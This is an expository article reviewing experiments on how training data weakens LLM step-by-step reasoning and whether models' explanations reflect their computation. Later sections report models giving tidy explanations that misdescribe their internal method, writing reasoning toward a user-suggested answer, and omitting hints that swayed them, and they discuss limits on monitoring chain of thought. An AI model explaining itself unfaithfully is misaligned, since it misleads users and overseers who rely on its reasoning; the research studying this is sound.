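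They trained four models with seven or eight billion parameters on chemistry questions. The example replies contained explanations but no separate reasoning trace. Afterwards, they tested one of the models, Qwen3-8B, on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. It wrote a complete trace for only 60% of them. Its accuracy was 98% when it wrote a trace and 80% overall, so its accuracy without a complete trace must have been about

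(0.80 − 0.60 × 0.98) / 0.40 ≈ 0.53

The model may have kept reasoning mainly on the easier problems, so we can't assume it would have scored 98% on the rest if it had reasoned through them too. Still, much of the lost accuracy seems to come from the problems where it didn't reason properly.

On the chemistry questions, Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B stopped writing complete traces, but their accuracy kept rising, to between 50% and 57%. A check that treated missing steps as a sign of decline would have flagged both models while they were improving.

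The format of the training examples was a large part of the cause. If an example leaves the reasoning space empty, ordinary training teaches the model to leave it empty too. When Twist and colleagues excluded the empty space from the calculation that adjusts the model, Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B kept writing complete reasoning traces for most of the maths problems. This makes it more plausible that the Alpaca stage contributed to the loss of reasoning in the junk-data study, because that stage also trained models on replies with little or no reasoning.

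Olmo-3-7B differed from the other three models. When it failed to produce a complete trace, it had usually started one but not finished it. Training it on reasoning traces from a stronger model made these failures more common, and afterwards it wrote a complete trace for only 22% of the GSM8K problems. Training on examples of reasoning therefore does not always repair the damage.

### Reasoning that came back after five updates

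*Fine Until Fine-Tuned* (Sheikh, 2026) describes a loss of reasoning that looked permanent until a little more training reversed it. Sheikh trained copies of Qwen3.5-9B-Base on the model's own correct solutions to maths problems, not on junk data. The drilled copy trained on 579 solutions about eight times each, while the once-trained copy trained on 4,480 different solutions once each. Both went through 140 updates, each an adjustment to the model after a batch of 32 examples.

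The two copies then solved about 95% of 221 competition problems they had not trained on, as the original model had. The difference between them appeared only after Sheikh trained both on something else.

| Later training | Drilled copy | Once-trained copy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.4 | 94.6 |
| One pass through everyday instructions | 86.0 | 94.8 |
| Instructions at three times the learning rate | 59.3 | 94.7 |
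| Puzzles with bare answers, at three times the learning rate | 22.5 | 94.8 |

A third copy was trained on the drilled problems just as often, but with a new solution each time, and it kept its accuracy. So the harm came from repeating the same texts, not from having only a few hundred problems. The effect went in the same direction in every run, but its size varied a lot. With the harsher instruction training, the drilled copy's extra loss of accuracy ranged from 12.6 to 61.1 points, depending on the run and the set of problems.

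These scores come from a test that forces the model to reason by starting its reply with the marker that opens a reasoning block. When the models could answer freely after the harsher instruction training, none of them opened a reasoning block, and each solved about a third of the problems or fewer. With the block already open, the once-trained copy solved 94.7%, so it had kept almost all of its ability to reason even though it no longer did so on its own.

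The drilled copy still did badly with the block open, often because it stopped after a few lines or repeated itself. Sheikh tried adding the word "Wait" whenever it stopped early, up to eight times per answer. This recovered 41% of its extra loss after the instruction training, but only 6.5% after the puzzles. By a criterion Sheikh set before the experiment, this counted as a real loss of competence.

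More training overturned that conclusion. Sheikh measured recovery as the share of the accuracy gap between the two copies that training had closed:

R = 1 − (gap after training / gap before training)

A single update on worked solutions to new problems raised the drilled copy from 59.3% to 84.7%. Five updates, which used 160 examples in all, closed 98% of the gap.

These examples might have retaught the model some maths, so Sheikh also tried the original model's replies to general chat prompts, which contained almost none. In these replies, the model opened the block, reasoned, and closed the block before answering. Twenty updates on them closed 98% of the gap after the instruction training and 97% after the puzzles. The model could hardly have learned competition maths from these replies, so it must have kept the ability.

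This weakens the junk-data study's argument from self-critique. A model may still be able to reason even if it fails to recover when someone tells it to reason or when software forces it to start.

### Why one repair worked and the other did not

By the same measure, the best repair of the junk-trained Llama closed about 14% of the gap with up to 50,000 examples, while Sheikh closed 98% with 160. The most likely reason is that all 160 examples showed a model reasoning before it answered, while most of the Alpaca examples did not. The success with general chat prompts also shows that a repair can teach reasoning without practice on the test's subject, a risk Xing and colleagues wanted to avoid.

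But the damage may also have been different. Sheikh used LoRA, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of added parameters. The original abilities were therefore still stored in the model, and the later training only had to stop the added parameters from interfering with them. Xing and colleagues changed every parameter, so their training could have overwritten some of the original abilities. Sheikh did not test training that changes every parameter and warns that relearning might be harder after it.

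The original model in the LoRA experiment was also already very good at the test problems. When Sheikh tried teaching it a new skill, multiplying five-digit numbers in base 7 within a limited number of tokens, the results were much worse. The drilled copy learned less than the once-trained one (37.9% correct versus 66.3%), and the harsher instruction training wiped out the skill in every copy. A small model's science reasoning might be more fragile than a strong model's maths.

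The loss of a step-by-step habit can't explain all of the damage to Llama, either. The junk model also did worse than its control on plain questions, with no request to write out steps. Some of the damage must therefore have another explanation, perhaps poorer factual knowledge or poorer comprehension of the questions. The gap was much larger with step-by-step prompts, at 14.9 points, and a lost habit could explain much of it.

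Researchers could test this with a small experiment. They could train the junk, control and base models on a few hundred of the base model's own worked answers on subjects other than science, then repeat ARC-Challenge with the first words of a reasoning step already written at the start of each reply. If the junk model caught up with the control model, it had mostly stopped using an ability it still had. If it reasoned at length and still fell 15 points short, the claim that junk damages reasoning itself would be much stronger.

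## Other training experiments in which data weakened step-by-step reasoning

Junk posts differ from other text in several ways, but other researchers have changed one property of the training text at a time. Some obvious defects, such as wrong numbers in a worked solution, did surprisingly little harm. However, models reasoned worse after training on some text that looks good.

Most of these researchers trained models on questions paired with replies or solutions, not on raw web text. Their results are evidence of which defects can weaken reasoning, but not of how common those defects are in the text that chatbots learn from.

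### Replies without the reasoning

Alibaba's Qwen3 models have a thinking mode, in which the model fills a reasoning block before it replies, and a no-thinking mode, in which the software supplies an empty block and the model replies straight away. In *Efficient Reasoning via Thought-Training and Thought-Free Inference*, Wu, Cao and colleagues (2025) tried to improve the no-thinking mode's answers, because long reasoning takes a lot of compute. They trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems with the reasoning written out in full, then tested it with the block left empty. They also tried mixing in training examples with an empty block.

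The hardest of the four tests was AIME24, the 30 problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The model tried each problem 16 times, and a problem counted as solved if at least one attempt was right.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Reasoning block in the test | AIME24 score | Average output in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond Alibaba's own | Filled | 80.0 | 13,173 |
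| None beyond Alibaba's own | Empty | 50.0 | 3,581 |
| Examples with full reasoning | Empty | 76.6 | 7,961 |
| The same, mixed with examples without reasoning | Empty | 43.3 | 1,642 |

Adding the examples without reasoning lowered the model's score on one test by 33.3 points, or ten problems out of 30. Scores on the other three tests also fell, though only from 93.0% to 90.3% on the easier school problems of GSM8K. Wu and colleagues report that accuracy dropped noticeably on all four tests even when these examples made up just 1% of the training data.

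The drop is smaller when measured from the model's score before any of this training. With an empty block, it solved 15 problems before the training and 13 afterwards, a difference that could be chance. So the examples without reasoning mostly cancelled the benefit of the examples with reasoning, and there is little sign that they removed any ability the model had before. Wu and colleagues also trained a copy on examples with the reasoning cut out. Its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, was 91.2%, down from 93.2%, and its GSM8K score barely changed.

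An AIME answer is a whole number of at most three digits, so a model that writes 7,961 tokens after an empty block has not gone straight to the answer. Much of the reasoning had probably just moved from the block into the reply, although Wu and colleagues describe their model as reasoning implicitly. If the reasoning did move, the examples without reasoning did harm in the same way as the empty reasoning space that Twist and colleagues studied, by teaching the model to stop writing steps.

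Training replies can also contain steps but too few of them. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on about 4,600 maths problems with either short, textbook-style solutions or long traces from a reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, that included false starts and checks. The long traces raised the average score on four maths tests from 54.2 to 66.3, but the short solutions lowered it to 43.8. A developer filtering training data for quality would probably keep the short solutions.

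The paper prints one short solution in full. The problem asks for how many integers n this expression is a real number:

√((log n² − (log n)²) / (log n − 3))

The solution has numbered steps with headings. It concludes that n must be above 1,000 and also no more than 100, notes the contradiction, drops one of the two conditions and answers 100. The correct answer is 901. Someone who checked only for a plan and a full set of steps would be satisfied with this solution.

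### Wrong numbers and scrambled steps

Li and colleagues then damaged the long traces in various ways and trained a new copy of the model on each version.

| Long traces used for training | Average score on four maths tests |
|---|---|
| None | 54.2 |
| Correct | 66.3 |
| All ending in a wrong answer | 63.1 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
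| All steps deleted, final solution kept | 49.5 |
| All steps replaced by steps from other problems | 44.5 |

(The paper lists an average of 56.7 for the model before training, but the four scores beside it average 54.2, which is also the figure in the paper's running text.)

Two of the four tests have only 30 and 40 problems, so differences of three or four points in the average may well be due to chance. It is unclear, then, whether wrong answers or random digits did any harm as long as some digits were right. Shuffling the steps did have an effect, but it mostly kept the model from improving, and its average stayed about where it had been before training. The only models that ended up clearly worse than they started were those trained with deleted steps, with foreign steps, or on nothing but random digits.

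The shuffled traces also changed how the model's reasoning looked. More than 92% of its responses began with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", although there was nothing yet to reconsider. These responses were longer than those of the model trained on intact traces. The model trained on steps from other problems would still give plenty of reasoning if a user asked for it, but it would sometimes announce a "Case 2" without having given a Case 1.

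*Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data* (Havrilla and Iyer, 2024) found a similar contrast in arithmetic between local errors and errors that spread to later steps. In solving 17 × 24, a local error would be misprinting 340 as 940 but still reaching 408. A spreading error would be writing 350 instead of 340, then adding 68 to get 418.

In one experiment, Pythia-410m, a model with 410 million parameters, was trained on 20,000 worked examples per task. It learned to add numbers of up to ten digits perfectly even when every example had 70% of its digits corrupted, but it failed at 90%. Errors that carried into later steps did much more harm. When each newly computed number had more than a 50% chance of such an error, the model failed at every task, and finding the median of a list went wrong at lower rates.

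Havrilla and Iyer also deleted lines from the worked solutions. Accuracy on addition dropped to about 60% when three quarters of the lines were missing from every example, but was 91% when all of them were missing. Partial solutions were worse than none on this task, possibly because the gaps fell in different places each time and left the model with no consistent format to learn.

### Why random errors do so little harm

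Suppose someone replaces a share c of the digits in a set of worked solutions, and draws each replacement at random from 0 to 9. In any given place, the digits then appear with these probabilities:

P(the correct digit) = (1 − c) + c/10

P(any particular wrong digit) = c/10

With c = 0.7, the correct digit appears 37% of the time and each wrong digit only 7% of the time. Next-word training teaches the model roughly these frequencies, so the correct digit is still its best guess. With c = 1, all ten digits are equally common, so the model can't learn which one is correct. This fits the scores Li and colleagues reported, which were 62.0 at c = 0.7 and 2.7 at c = 1.

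The calculation doesn't account for the model having to work out the correct digit from earlier steps that are also corrupted. Havrilla and Iyer suggest that the model draws on several earlier steps, so that no single wrong one matters much. This no longer works when an error carries through the later steps, because they are all consistent with the mistake. It also wouldn't work for a false fact that many texts repeat, because those texts all make the same error.

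Traces with wrong final answers were nearly as useful as correct ones, which random digits can't explain. The most likely reason is that the model could already do most of the maths. It had scored 84.8% on MATH-500 before training, and 7,000 long traces improved it about as much as 17,000 did. The training seems to have taught it to try an approach, check it and sometimes backtrack. A trace can demonstrate this and still end in a wrong answer. Shuffling the steps ruins the demonstration, because a check no longer follows the calculation it is supposed to check.

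The wording of the steps may matter little. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) reports that, on multiplication and similar problems, removing everything from the steps except numbers and symbols had little effect on accuracy. The paper's explanation is that the steps mainly store intermediate results, as variables do in a computer program.

### Reasoning traces from the wrong maze

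If steps only stored results, steps from an unrelated problem should be useless. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Semantics* by training small models from scratch, with about 380 million parameters, to find a path from a start cell to a goal in mazes on a 30 by 30 grid. Before the path, the model had to write a trace of A*, a standard search algorithm. The trace lists every cell the algorithm considers or finishes with, along with the distance travelled so far and an estimate of the distance left.

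The A* search algorithm has strict rules, so a program can check every line of an A* trace. Nobody can do this reliably for pages of reasoning in English, because a reader has to guess what a vague step means.

Some models trained on mazes with correct paths and correct traces. Others trained on the same mazes and paths, but each maze came with the trace of a different maze.

| Traces in the training data | Mazes without loops | Cave-like mazes |
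|---|---|---|
| None, only the path | 10.0 | Not reported |
| Correct | 79.9 | 56.2 |
| From a different maze | 83.3 | 89.1 |

These figures are the percentage of new mazes of the same type that each model solved. The models trained on mismatched traces did at least as well as those trained on correct ones, and on the cave-like mazes they did far better. But none of their correct answers came with a valid trace. Valmeekam and colleagues repeated the cave-like experiment with a different random starting point and with a different shuffle of the traces, and the models trained on mismatched traces did better each time.

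Models trained on correct traces also sometimes wrote an invalid trace and then a correct path. On cave-like mazes, 81.1% of the correct answers had a valid trace. For a model trained on a smaller set of mazes without loops, the share was 87.9% on problems of familiar difficulty and 51.8% on the longest problems. In about 8% of all responses from the main model for mazes without loops, the trace followed the rules of A*, but the final path differed from the one the trace led to.

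Further training made the split wider in one case. Valmeekam and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever outputs earn a reward, on the model that had learned from correct traces of cave-like mazes. Its accuracy on those mazes rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its correct answers with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Checking this model's steps would have suggested that it was getting worse just as it was getting better. (The model for mazes without loops kept its traces valid under the same treatment.)

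The trace of another maze could help by giving the model more computation before it has to produce a path. A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token and can use the internal results from earlier tokens when it computes later ones. It could therefore work on the maze it was given while printing a long, irrelevant trace. The path in each training example was still correct, so the model still had to learn to solve that maze. The content of the mismatched trace was no use for predicting the path, and training would have taught the model to ignore it.

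In a related argument, *State over Tokens* (2025) recommends treating reasoning tokens as the stored state of a computation, which need not match what the tokens mean in English. Valmeekam and colleagues more tentatively suggest that the intermediate tokens work like an addition to the prompt that happens to make a good answer more likely. They also found that when they replaced only some of the traces, accuracy fell at first, then recovered as they replaced more. As with the deleted lines in the arithmetic experiment, the consistency of the traces seemed to matter more than their content.

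The result is weaker for an ordinary language model. In an experiment reported in an appendix, Valmeekam and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 50,000 mazes without loops, with the traces in plain English.

| Training data for Qwen3-8B-Base | Familiar mazes | New mazes with long corridors | New caves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the path | 99.7 | 78.2 | 61.5 |
| Correct traces | 100.0 | 99.3 | 53.4 |
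| Traces from a different maze | 98.0 | 76.6 | 38.1 |

Valmeekam and colleagues consider this result largely consistent with their main experiment, but it matches only half of those findings. The model could again give correct answers after invalid traces. However, mismatched traces were no better than no trace at all, and correct traces added more than 20 points on the mazes with long corridors. Valmeekam and colleagues note that Qwen's earlier training may have included maze problems. A pretrained model may therefore need less help from extra tokens and gain more from steps that make sense.

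### Questions with a shortcut

All the defects described so far were visible in the training examples. Shortcut data is harder to spot because the questions are clear and the answers are correct. Its defect is that a crude rule also gives the correct answer.

Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, found this in datasets on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or want. A typical question describes people moving an object between containers and asks where one person thinks another person thinks it is. In the dataset ExploreToM, 58% of the questions ask about a room, and naming the only or most prominent room in the story is right 98% of the time. For the rest, naming the last container mentioned is right 72% of the time. Together these rules score

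0.58 × 0.98 + 0.42 × 0.72 ≈ 0.87

without any attention to what anyone believes.

Zhong and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 on ExploreToM with reinforcement learning. The models had to write their reasoning before each answer, and they earned one reward for using the right format and another for answering correctly. The researchers then tested them on ExploreToM and on a different dataset, Hi-ToM.

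| Model | ExploreToM, before and after | Hi-ToM, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 49.5 → 93.2 | 38.5 → 31.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 62.0 → 94.3 | 43.6 → 35.3 |

The models nearly mastered the familiar test and got worse at the new one. Other language models, acting as judges, also rated their written reasoning below that of the untrained model, and Zhong and colleagues report that it was logically unsound about 90% of the time. In one example, the question is about what Nathan thinks Emma thinks Jack thinks about some beans. The model works out what Jack saw and then attributes Jack's belief to Emma and Nathan too, without considering what either of them knew.

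This could happen because the reward depended on the format and the final answer, so faulty reasoning that led to the correct room received the same reward as sound reasoning. But reinforcement learning itself wasn't the cause, since models trained only on the correct answers, with no reasoning, lost about as much on Hi-ToM. When Zhong and colleagues used the reward on a dataset without known shortcuts, the 7B model's accuracy rose from 46.4% to 89.1% and the judges' average rating for logical consistency rose from 4.2 to 8.3 out of 10. Even there, in about 15% of its mistakes, the model reasoned soundly but picked the wrong option.

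Hi-ToM is a poor measure of the loss in reasoning. Zhong and colleagues found that it has the worst shortcut of all, a rule about where the object was when a certain person left, which gives the correct answer 95% of the time. Models might score lower partly because they had learned ExploreToM's shortcuts, which don't work on Hi-ToM. The judges' ratings are more direct evidence that the reasoning got worse, but they come from language models rather than a formal check like the one for mazes.

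### Repeated text

In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026), Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters on educational web pages. In each run, 90% of the training tokens came from pages that appeared once, and the other 10% came from a smaller pool of pages that were repeated. They varied the size of this pool and the number of repeats, but kept the total number of tokens drawn from it the same.

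These experiments measured only loss on new text, a score for how badly a model predicts each next token. The most harmful number of repeats raised loss by 1.0% to 4.2%. Repeating a tiny pool of data thousands of times, or a large pool a few times, usually did less harm. For the largest model, the worst case was about 155 repeats of a pool of 4.5 million tokens.

Repeating training data wastes a lot of computing power. Loss falls very slowly as training computation increases, so offsetting even a small rise in loss takes much more computation. Chudnovsky and colleagues estimate that the largest model performed only as well as one trained without repeats on two thirds of the computation. This doesn't show that the model lost any reasoning ability, and models this small have little to lose. Sheikh's experiment provides better evidence on repetition and reasoning. In it, a model that had trained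 on the same solutions eight times did worse after later tuning.

Chudnovsky and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that training models on their whole training set about four times did almost no harm. This is another reason to doubt that three passes through the junk posts caused the losses in the junk-post experiment.

### Text that earlier models wrote

As more of the web comes from chatbots, new models will train partly on the output of old ones. Researchers call the resulting decline model collapse. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) credits Shumailov and colleagues (2024) with finding that rare content disappears first over successive generations of models. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found that developers can avoid collapse by adding model-generated text to the original human text instead of replacing it.

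Le reproduced both effects on a small scale. In one experiment, Le trained a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it, on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. Each new generation of the model trained on text generated by the previous one. After twelve generations, the training text had 20% of its original rare words, and a sample from the model read "struggle of the on that may inheritable detected i hybrids, kept." With 30% fresh human text in every generation, 75% of the rare words remained. When Le kept all the earlier text, none were lost.

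OPT-125m, a small pretrained language model, degraded less. After ten generations of training only on model output, it kept 59% of its rare words. When 30% of the training text was fresh, it kept 81%. Le also trained models on 2,000 invented facts, some of which changed from one generation to the next. The faster the facts changed, the more often the models gave outdated answers.

These experiments measured vocabulary, prediction and recall, none of which required a chain of steps. Long worked solutions are rare in ordinary text, so they might be among the first things to disappear, but this is a guess. Machine-written training data isn't bad in itself. The long traces that helped Qwen2.5-32B came from another model, and the copy that Sheikh trained once on the model's own correct solutions kept its accuracy. Checking the answers adds information that the model's raw output lacks, and Le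 counts such checks among the known remedies for collapse.

### Effects on answers and on visible steps

| Defect in the training data | Effect on answers | Effect on visible steps |
|---|---|---|
| Replies without reasoning (Wu and colleagues) | Cancelled the gain from examples with reasoning, from 76.6 to 43.3 on AIME24 | Output on AIME24 shrank to about a fifth |
| Short, textbook-style solutions (Li and colleagues) | Average fell from 54.2 to 43.8 | Shorter replies |
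| Local errors (Havrilla and Iyer) | None on addition with up to 70% of digits corrupted | The model still learned the correct procedure |
| Spreading errors (Havrilla and Iyer) | Failure on every task once errors were frequent | The model did not learn the correct procedure |
| Shuffled steps (Li and colleagues) | Most of the gain from training lost | Longer, but out of order |
| Traces from a different maze (Valmeekam and colleagues) | Small models did as well as with correct traces, or better; Qwen3-8B mostly did no better than with no traces | Always invalid |
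| Shortcuts (Zhong and colleagues) | Better on the familiar test, worse on a new one | Present, but rated less sound than before training |
| Repeated text (Chudnovsky and colleagues) | Slightly worse prediction; reasoning not tested | Not tested |
| Text from earlier models (Le) | Rare words lost and facts outdated; reasoning not tested | Not tested |

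## Experiments on whether a model's explanation describes how it got its answer

The popular test relies on a model's own account of something it did earlier, whatever data the model was trained on. Researchers have tested in several ways whether such accounts are true.

### What the model receives when a user asks how it got its answer

When a user asks "how did you get that?", the software sends the model the conversation so far, ending with that question. The model has no log of its earlier computation, so the explanation is a new piece of writing.

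Whether a reasoning model can reread the trace it wrote before its answer depends on the company. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* says the software carries inputs and outputs over to the next step of a conversation but discards the reasoning tokens. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* says the older models o3 and o4-mini worked the same way, and that users saw their reasoning only as a summary. For the gpt-oss models, which developers can run themselves, OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* advises developers to drop the earlier reasoning once the model has given its final answer, and not to show the raw text to end users.

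Claude can keep more of its earlier reasoning. Anthropic's *Thinking* describes a system in which the developer's program receives an encrypted copy of the full reasoning and returns it with the next message. Anthropic's server then decrypts the copy to rebuild the model's input. If the developer drops the copy, the model does not see its earlier reasoning, according to an Anthropic support page. Developers can choose whether to keep or clear earlier reasoning, according to Anthropic's *Context editing*. However, in June 2026 Anthropic's *Context windows* still described a system that stripped earlier reasoning automatically, so the practice has either changed or varies between models.

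Users never see Claude's raw reasoning. Depending on the settings, they see a summary or nothing, and newer models show nothing by default. A different model writes the summary, and the model that did the reasoning doesn't receive it. So a user who asks about a line in the summary may be asking about words the model never received.

Anthropic warns that several recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, might refuse a request that tries to get their internal reasoning into the reply. "How did you get that?" is probably too mild to trigger a refusal, but insisting on the exact original reasoning might. Someone using the popular test would then mistake a refusal that only reflects company policy for a symptom of damage.

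These documents describe the services that developers build on, and the companies' own chat apps may treat earlier reasoning differently. A user generally can't tell from the chat window whether the model has access to its earlier reasoning when it writes an explanation.

### Where an explanation can come from

A model that worked through 17 × 24 in writing before it answered 408 can repeat those steps from the conversation when asked to explain its answer. If it wrote only 408, it has to come up with steps that someone could use to get that number. Those steps might match what happened inside the model, but the model can write them without any information about whether they do.

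The user wants a report on the model's internal states, which is partly possible. When a model processes a conversation, it computes internal results for every token, including those in its earlier answer, and it can draw on these results while it writes the explanation. But if the software has removed the reasoning trace, the model processes its answer without the text that led to it, and the internal results will differ from the original ones.

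Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gives four conditions for a model's report on its internal state to be genuine. The report must be accurate, and it must depend on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different report. This dependence must run inside the model and not through text it has already written. Finally, the model must have registered something about its own state before describing it. A model could fail this last condition by writing "I am thinking about love" only because its internal state made the word "love" more likely.

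When a model explains its answer by reading back the steps it wrote, the explanation doesn't meet the requirement that it depend internally on how the model got the answer, although it may be the most useful kind of explanation for a user. When a model instead reconstructs a plausible method, the explanation fails the more basic requirement that it depend on how the model got the answer at all, because the model would write the same long multiplication whether it had calculated 408 or remembered it.

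### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic compared a model's explanation with the computation inside it. Their method breaks a model's internal activity into features and traces which features influence which others. A feature is a pattern that responds to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 9. They applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, as it added 36 and 59.

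The model worked on the sum along two paths at once. One estimated the size of the result. Features for adding something near 57 fed into a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which led to a feature for a sum near 92. The other path dealt only with the last digits. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 led to a feature for a sum ending in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

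The researchers then asked the model to answer in one word, and it wrote 95. When they asked how it got that, it replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to get 9. This is a correct method that schools teach, but the traced computation contained no carrying. The model instead used the rough estimate to account for the extra ten. The researchers also traced the longer conversation in which they asked for the explanation, and found the same features behind the answer.

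The researchers attribute the mismatch to two separate kinds of learning. A model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, where people carry the 1. It learns to add through whatever internal adjustments make it better at predicting the right digits, and nothing in training requires its explanation to match its method.

The last-digit feature was also active in text that wasn't written as an addition problem. In one citation, the model had to predict the publication year for volume 36 of a journal. The journal started in 1960, so the year was 1959 + 36 = 1995, and the feature for 6 plus 9 was active. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature takes part in the calculation.

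Other models seem to add in other ways. Kantamneni and Tegmark's *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* studied three mid-sized models and found that they represent numbers on a kind of helix, or spiral, where each number has a position along the length and an angle around the axis. The paper proposes that the models add by combining these angles, much as you add hours on a clock face. Schools don't teach this method either, so a model that added this way but described carrying the 1 would also be giving an unfaithful explanation.

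The example from Claude 3.5 Haiku is one sum in one model, and the tracing method captures only part of what a model does. The researchers presented cases where the method worked well and acknowledged that it often doesn't. So we can't infer from this example how often explanations are wrong. It shows that a model with no sign of damage from junk data can answer correctly and give tidy steps that misdescribe its computation. A ZDNET reader who asked this model for its steps would rightly pass it, but would learn nothing from the explanation about how it got 95.

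### Whether models can report on their internal states

Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, tested a model's self-reports by changing its internal state and asking whether it noticed. To find the internal pattern for a word such as "dust", he recorded the model's activity after the request "Tell me about dust" and subtracted its average activity for other words. He then told the model that researchers might inject a thought into it, added the pattern to its activity and asked whether it detected an injected thought.

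The model had to say yes and name the right concept before mentioning the word in any other way. Otherwise, a model that had already written about dust could work out the injected concept by reading its own reply. These results are for Claude Opus 4.1, which, along with Opus 4, did best of the nine Claude models tested.

| What Lindsey injected and asked | Reports that met the standard, or false reports |
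|---|---|
| A concept, after explaining that this might happen | About 20% |
| Nothing, after the same explanation | 0 of 100 |
| A random pattern, at much greater strength | 9 of 100 |
| A concept, asking only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual | 2 of 50 |

The 20% is interesting because the model made no false reports. A model that tended to say yes, or that guessed, would also have reported thoughts when there were none. A small rate of false reports is still possible, since a true rate of 3% would produce none in 100 trials about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Lindsey also injected the same patterns while asking unrelated yes-or-no questions, and this didn't make the model say yes more often.

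In most trials, though, the model detected nothing. In one trial with the concept "ocean", it denied detecting a thought and added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed". Even when it identified the concept, Lindsey could verify only that it had detected a thought and named the concept correctly. The model often also described how the thought felt, and he warns that it may have made up these details.

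Another experiment more closely resembles a user asking about an earlier answer. Lindsey put an unsuitable word, "bread", into the model's reply as if the model had written it, then asked whether it had meant to. The model usually called it an accident. But if he also injected the pattern for bread into the part of the conversation before the word, the model tended to accept the word as intentional. It was apparently checking its earlier internal state for a matching intention. So some models can, to a limited extent, access their internal state from before they answered.

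Detecting one strongly injected concept is much easier than reporting several steps of a calculation in the right order. The last row of the table suggests that models rarely mention even that one concept unless they are told what to look for.

The ability also depended on how the developer had trained the assistant. Models with only pretraining did no better than chance on the injection test, and some older Claude models did better in versions that the company had trained not to refuse requests. A chatbot may therefore decline to describe its own processing because of how its developer trained it to talk about itself, rather than because its reasoning is damaged.

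### Hints that change an answer without appearing in the reasoning

The steps a model writes before its answer can also hide how it got that answer. The Anthropic team gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that required multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and told it that a person had worked out the result by hand and got 4. The model can't calculate this cosine directly. Internally, it divided the suggested 4 by 5 to get 0.8, and presented 0.8 as the cosine.

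When the researchers suggested a different answer, the model wrote steps that led to that answer. They gave the same kind of hint for √0.64, a square root the model could calculate. The model worked out the root of 64 internally and reached the right result whatever the hint.

Tracing features is laborious, so most researchers test for this from the outside. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) gives a typical procedure for multiple-choice questions:

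1. Ask a question normally and record the model's choice.
2. Pick one of the other options at random.
3. Ask again, adding that a Stanford professor thinks this option is correct.
4. Keep only the questions where the model switches to the professor's option.
5. Check whether the chain of thought mentions the professor.

The score is then

share mentioning the hint = switched answers that mention it / all switched answers

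In earlier experiments, models' explanations often left out what had influenced their answers. According to Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) showed that a biasing feature of a prompt can change a model's answer while the explanation never mentions it. Jo also reports that Chen and colleagues, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), found that reasoning models mentioned the hints they had used only 25% to 39% of the time.

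These percentages need some care because a model that is unsure between two options might switch to the professor's by chance, in which case the hint had no influence to report. A more basic objection, stated in the title of the 2025 paper on explainability, is that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, the professor's remark might lead a model to consider option C first, and the model might then find a decent argument for C and follow it. The written argument omits the remark's influence, but it did help produce the answer. A model can also mention a hint that made no difference, so searching for the word "professor" can mislead in both directions.

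This objection persuades me that 25% shouldn't be treated as the share of honest explanations, but I find it less persuasive as a defence of the explanations themselves. A user who asks why the model chose C would want to know that a professor's name prompted it. *Lie to Me* (2026) credits other researchers with distinguishing faithfulness from monitorability, which is how well an observer can track a model by reading its reasoning. A chain of thought may contain nothing false and still be hard to monitor because it leaves out a key factor.

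Planted hints are artificial, but models also write unfaithful reasoning in response to ordinary questions. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports two forms of it. In the first, a model has a consistent bias and justifies the biased answers without mentioning the bias. For example, a model that leans towards "yes" could write a plausible argument for "yes" however someone words the question. In the second, a model takes a clearly illogical shortcut to simplify a problem. Reasoning models were generally more faithful than others but still did both.

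### An answer that the reasoning did not change

Jo studied a question that models can get wrong even without a hint. The user wants to wash their car at a car wash 100 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The correct answer is to drive, because the car has to be there.

Jo asked Qwen3-8B the question 210 times, with and without its thinking mode and with five different system prompts (the standing instructions that come before a conversation). The model recommended walking 194 times, recommended driving 10 times, and made no recommendation six times. The table gives the percentage of wrong recommendations among 20 answers for each combination of mode and system prompt.

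| System prompt | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85 | 85 |
| A role for the model | 90 | 90 |
| A role and a fixed answer format | 100 | 100 |
| A role and a note that the car is in the driveway | 100 | 85 |
| All of these | 100 | 85 |

Thinking before answering hardly helped. In one trace, the model compared walking speed, weather and effort, and briefly raised the possibility that the car was already parked near the car wash. It recommended walking without resolving that possibility.

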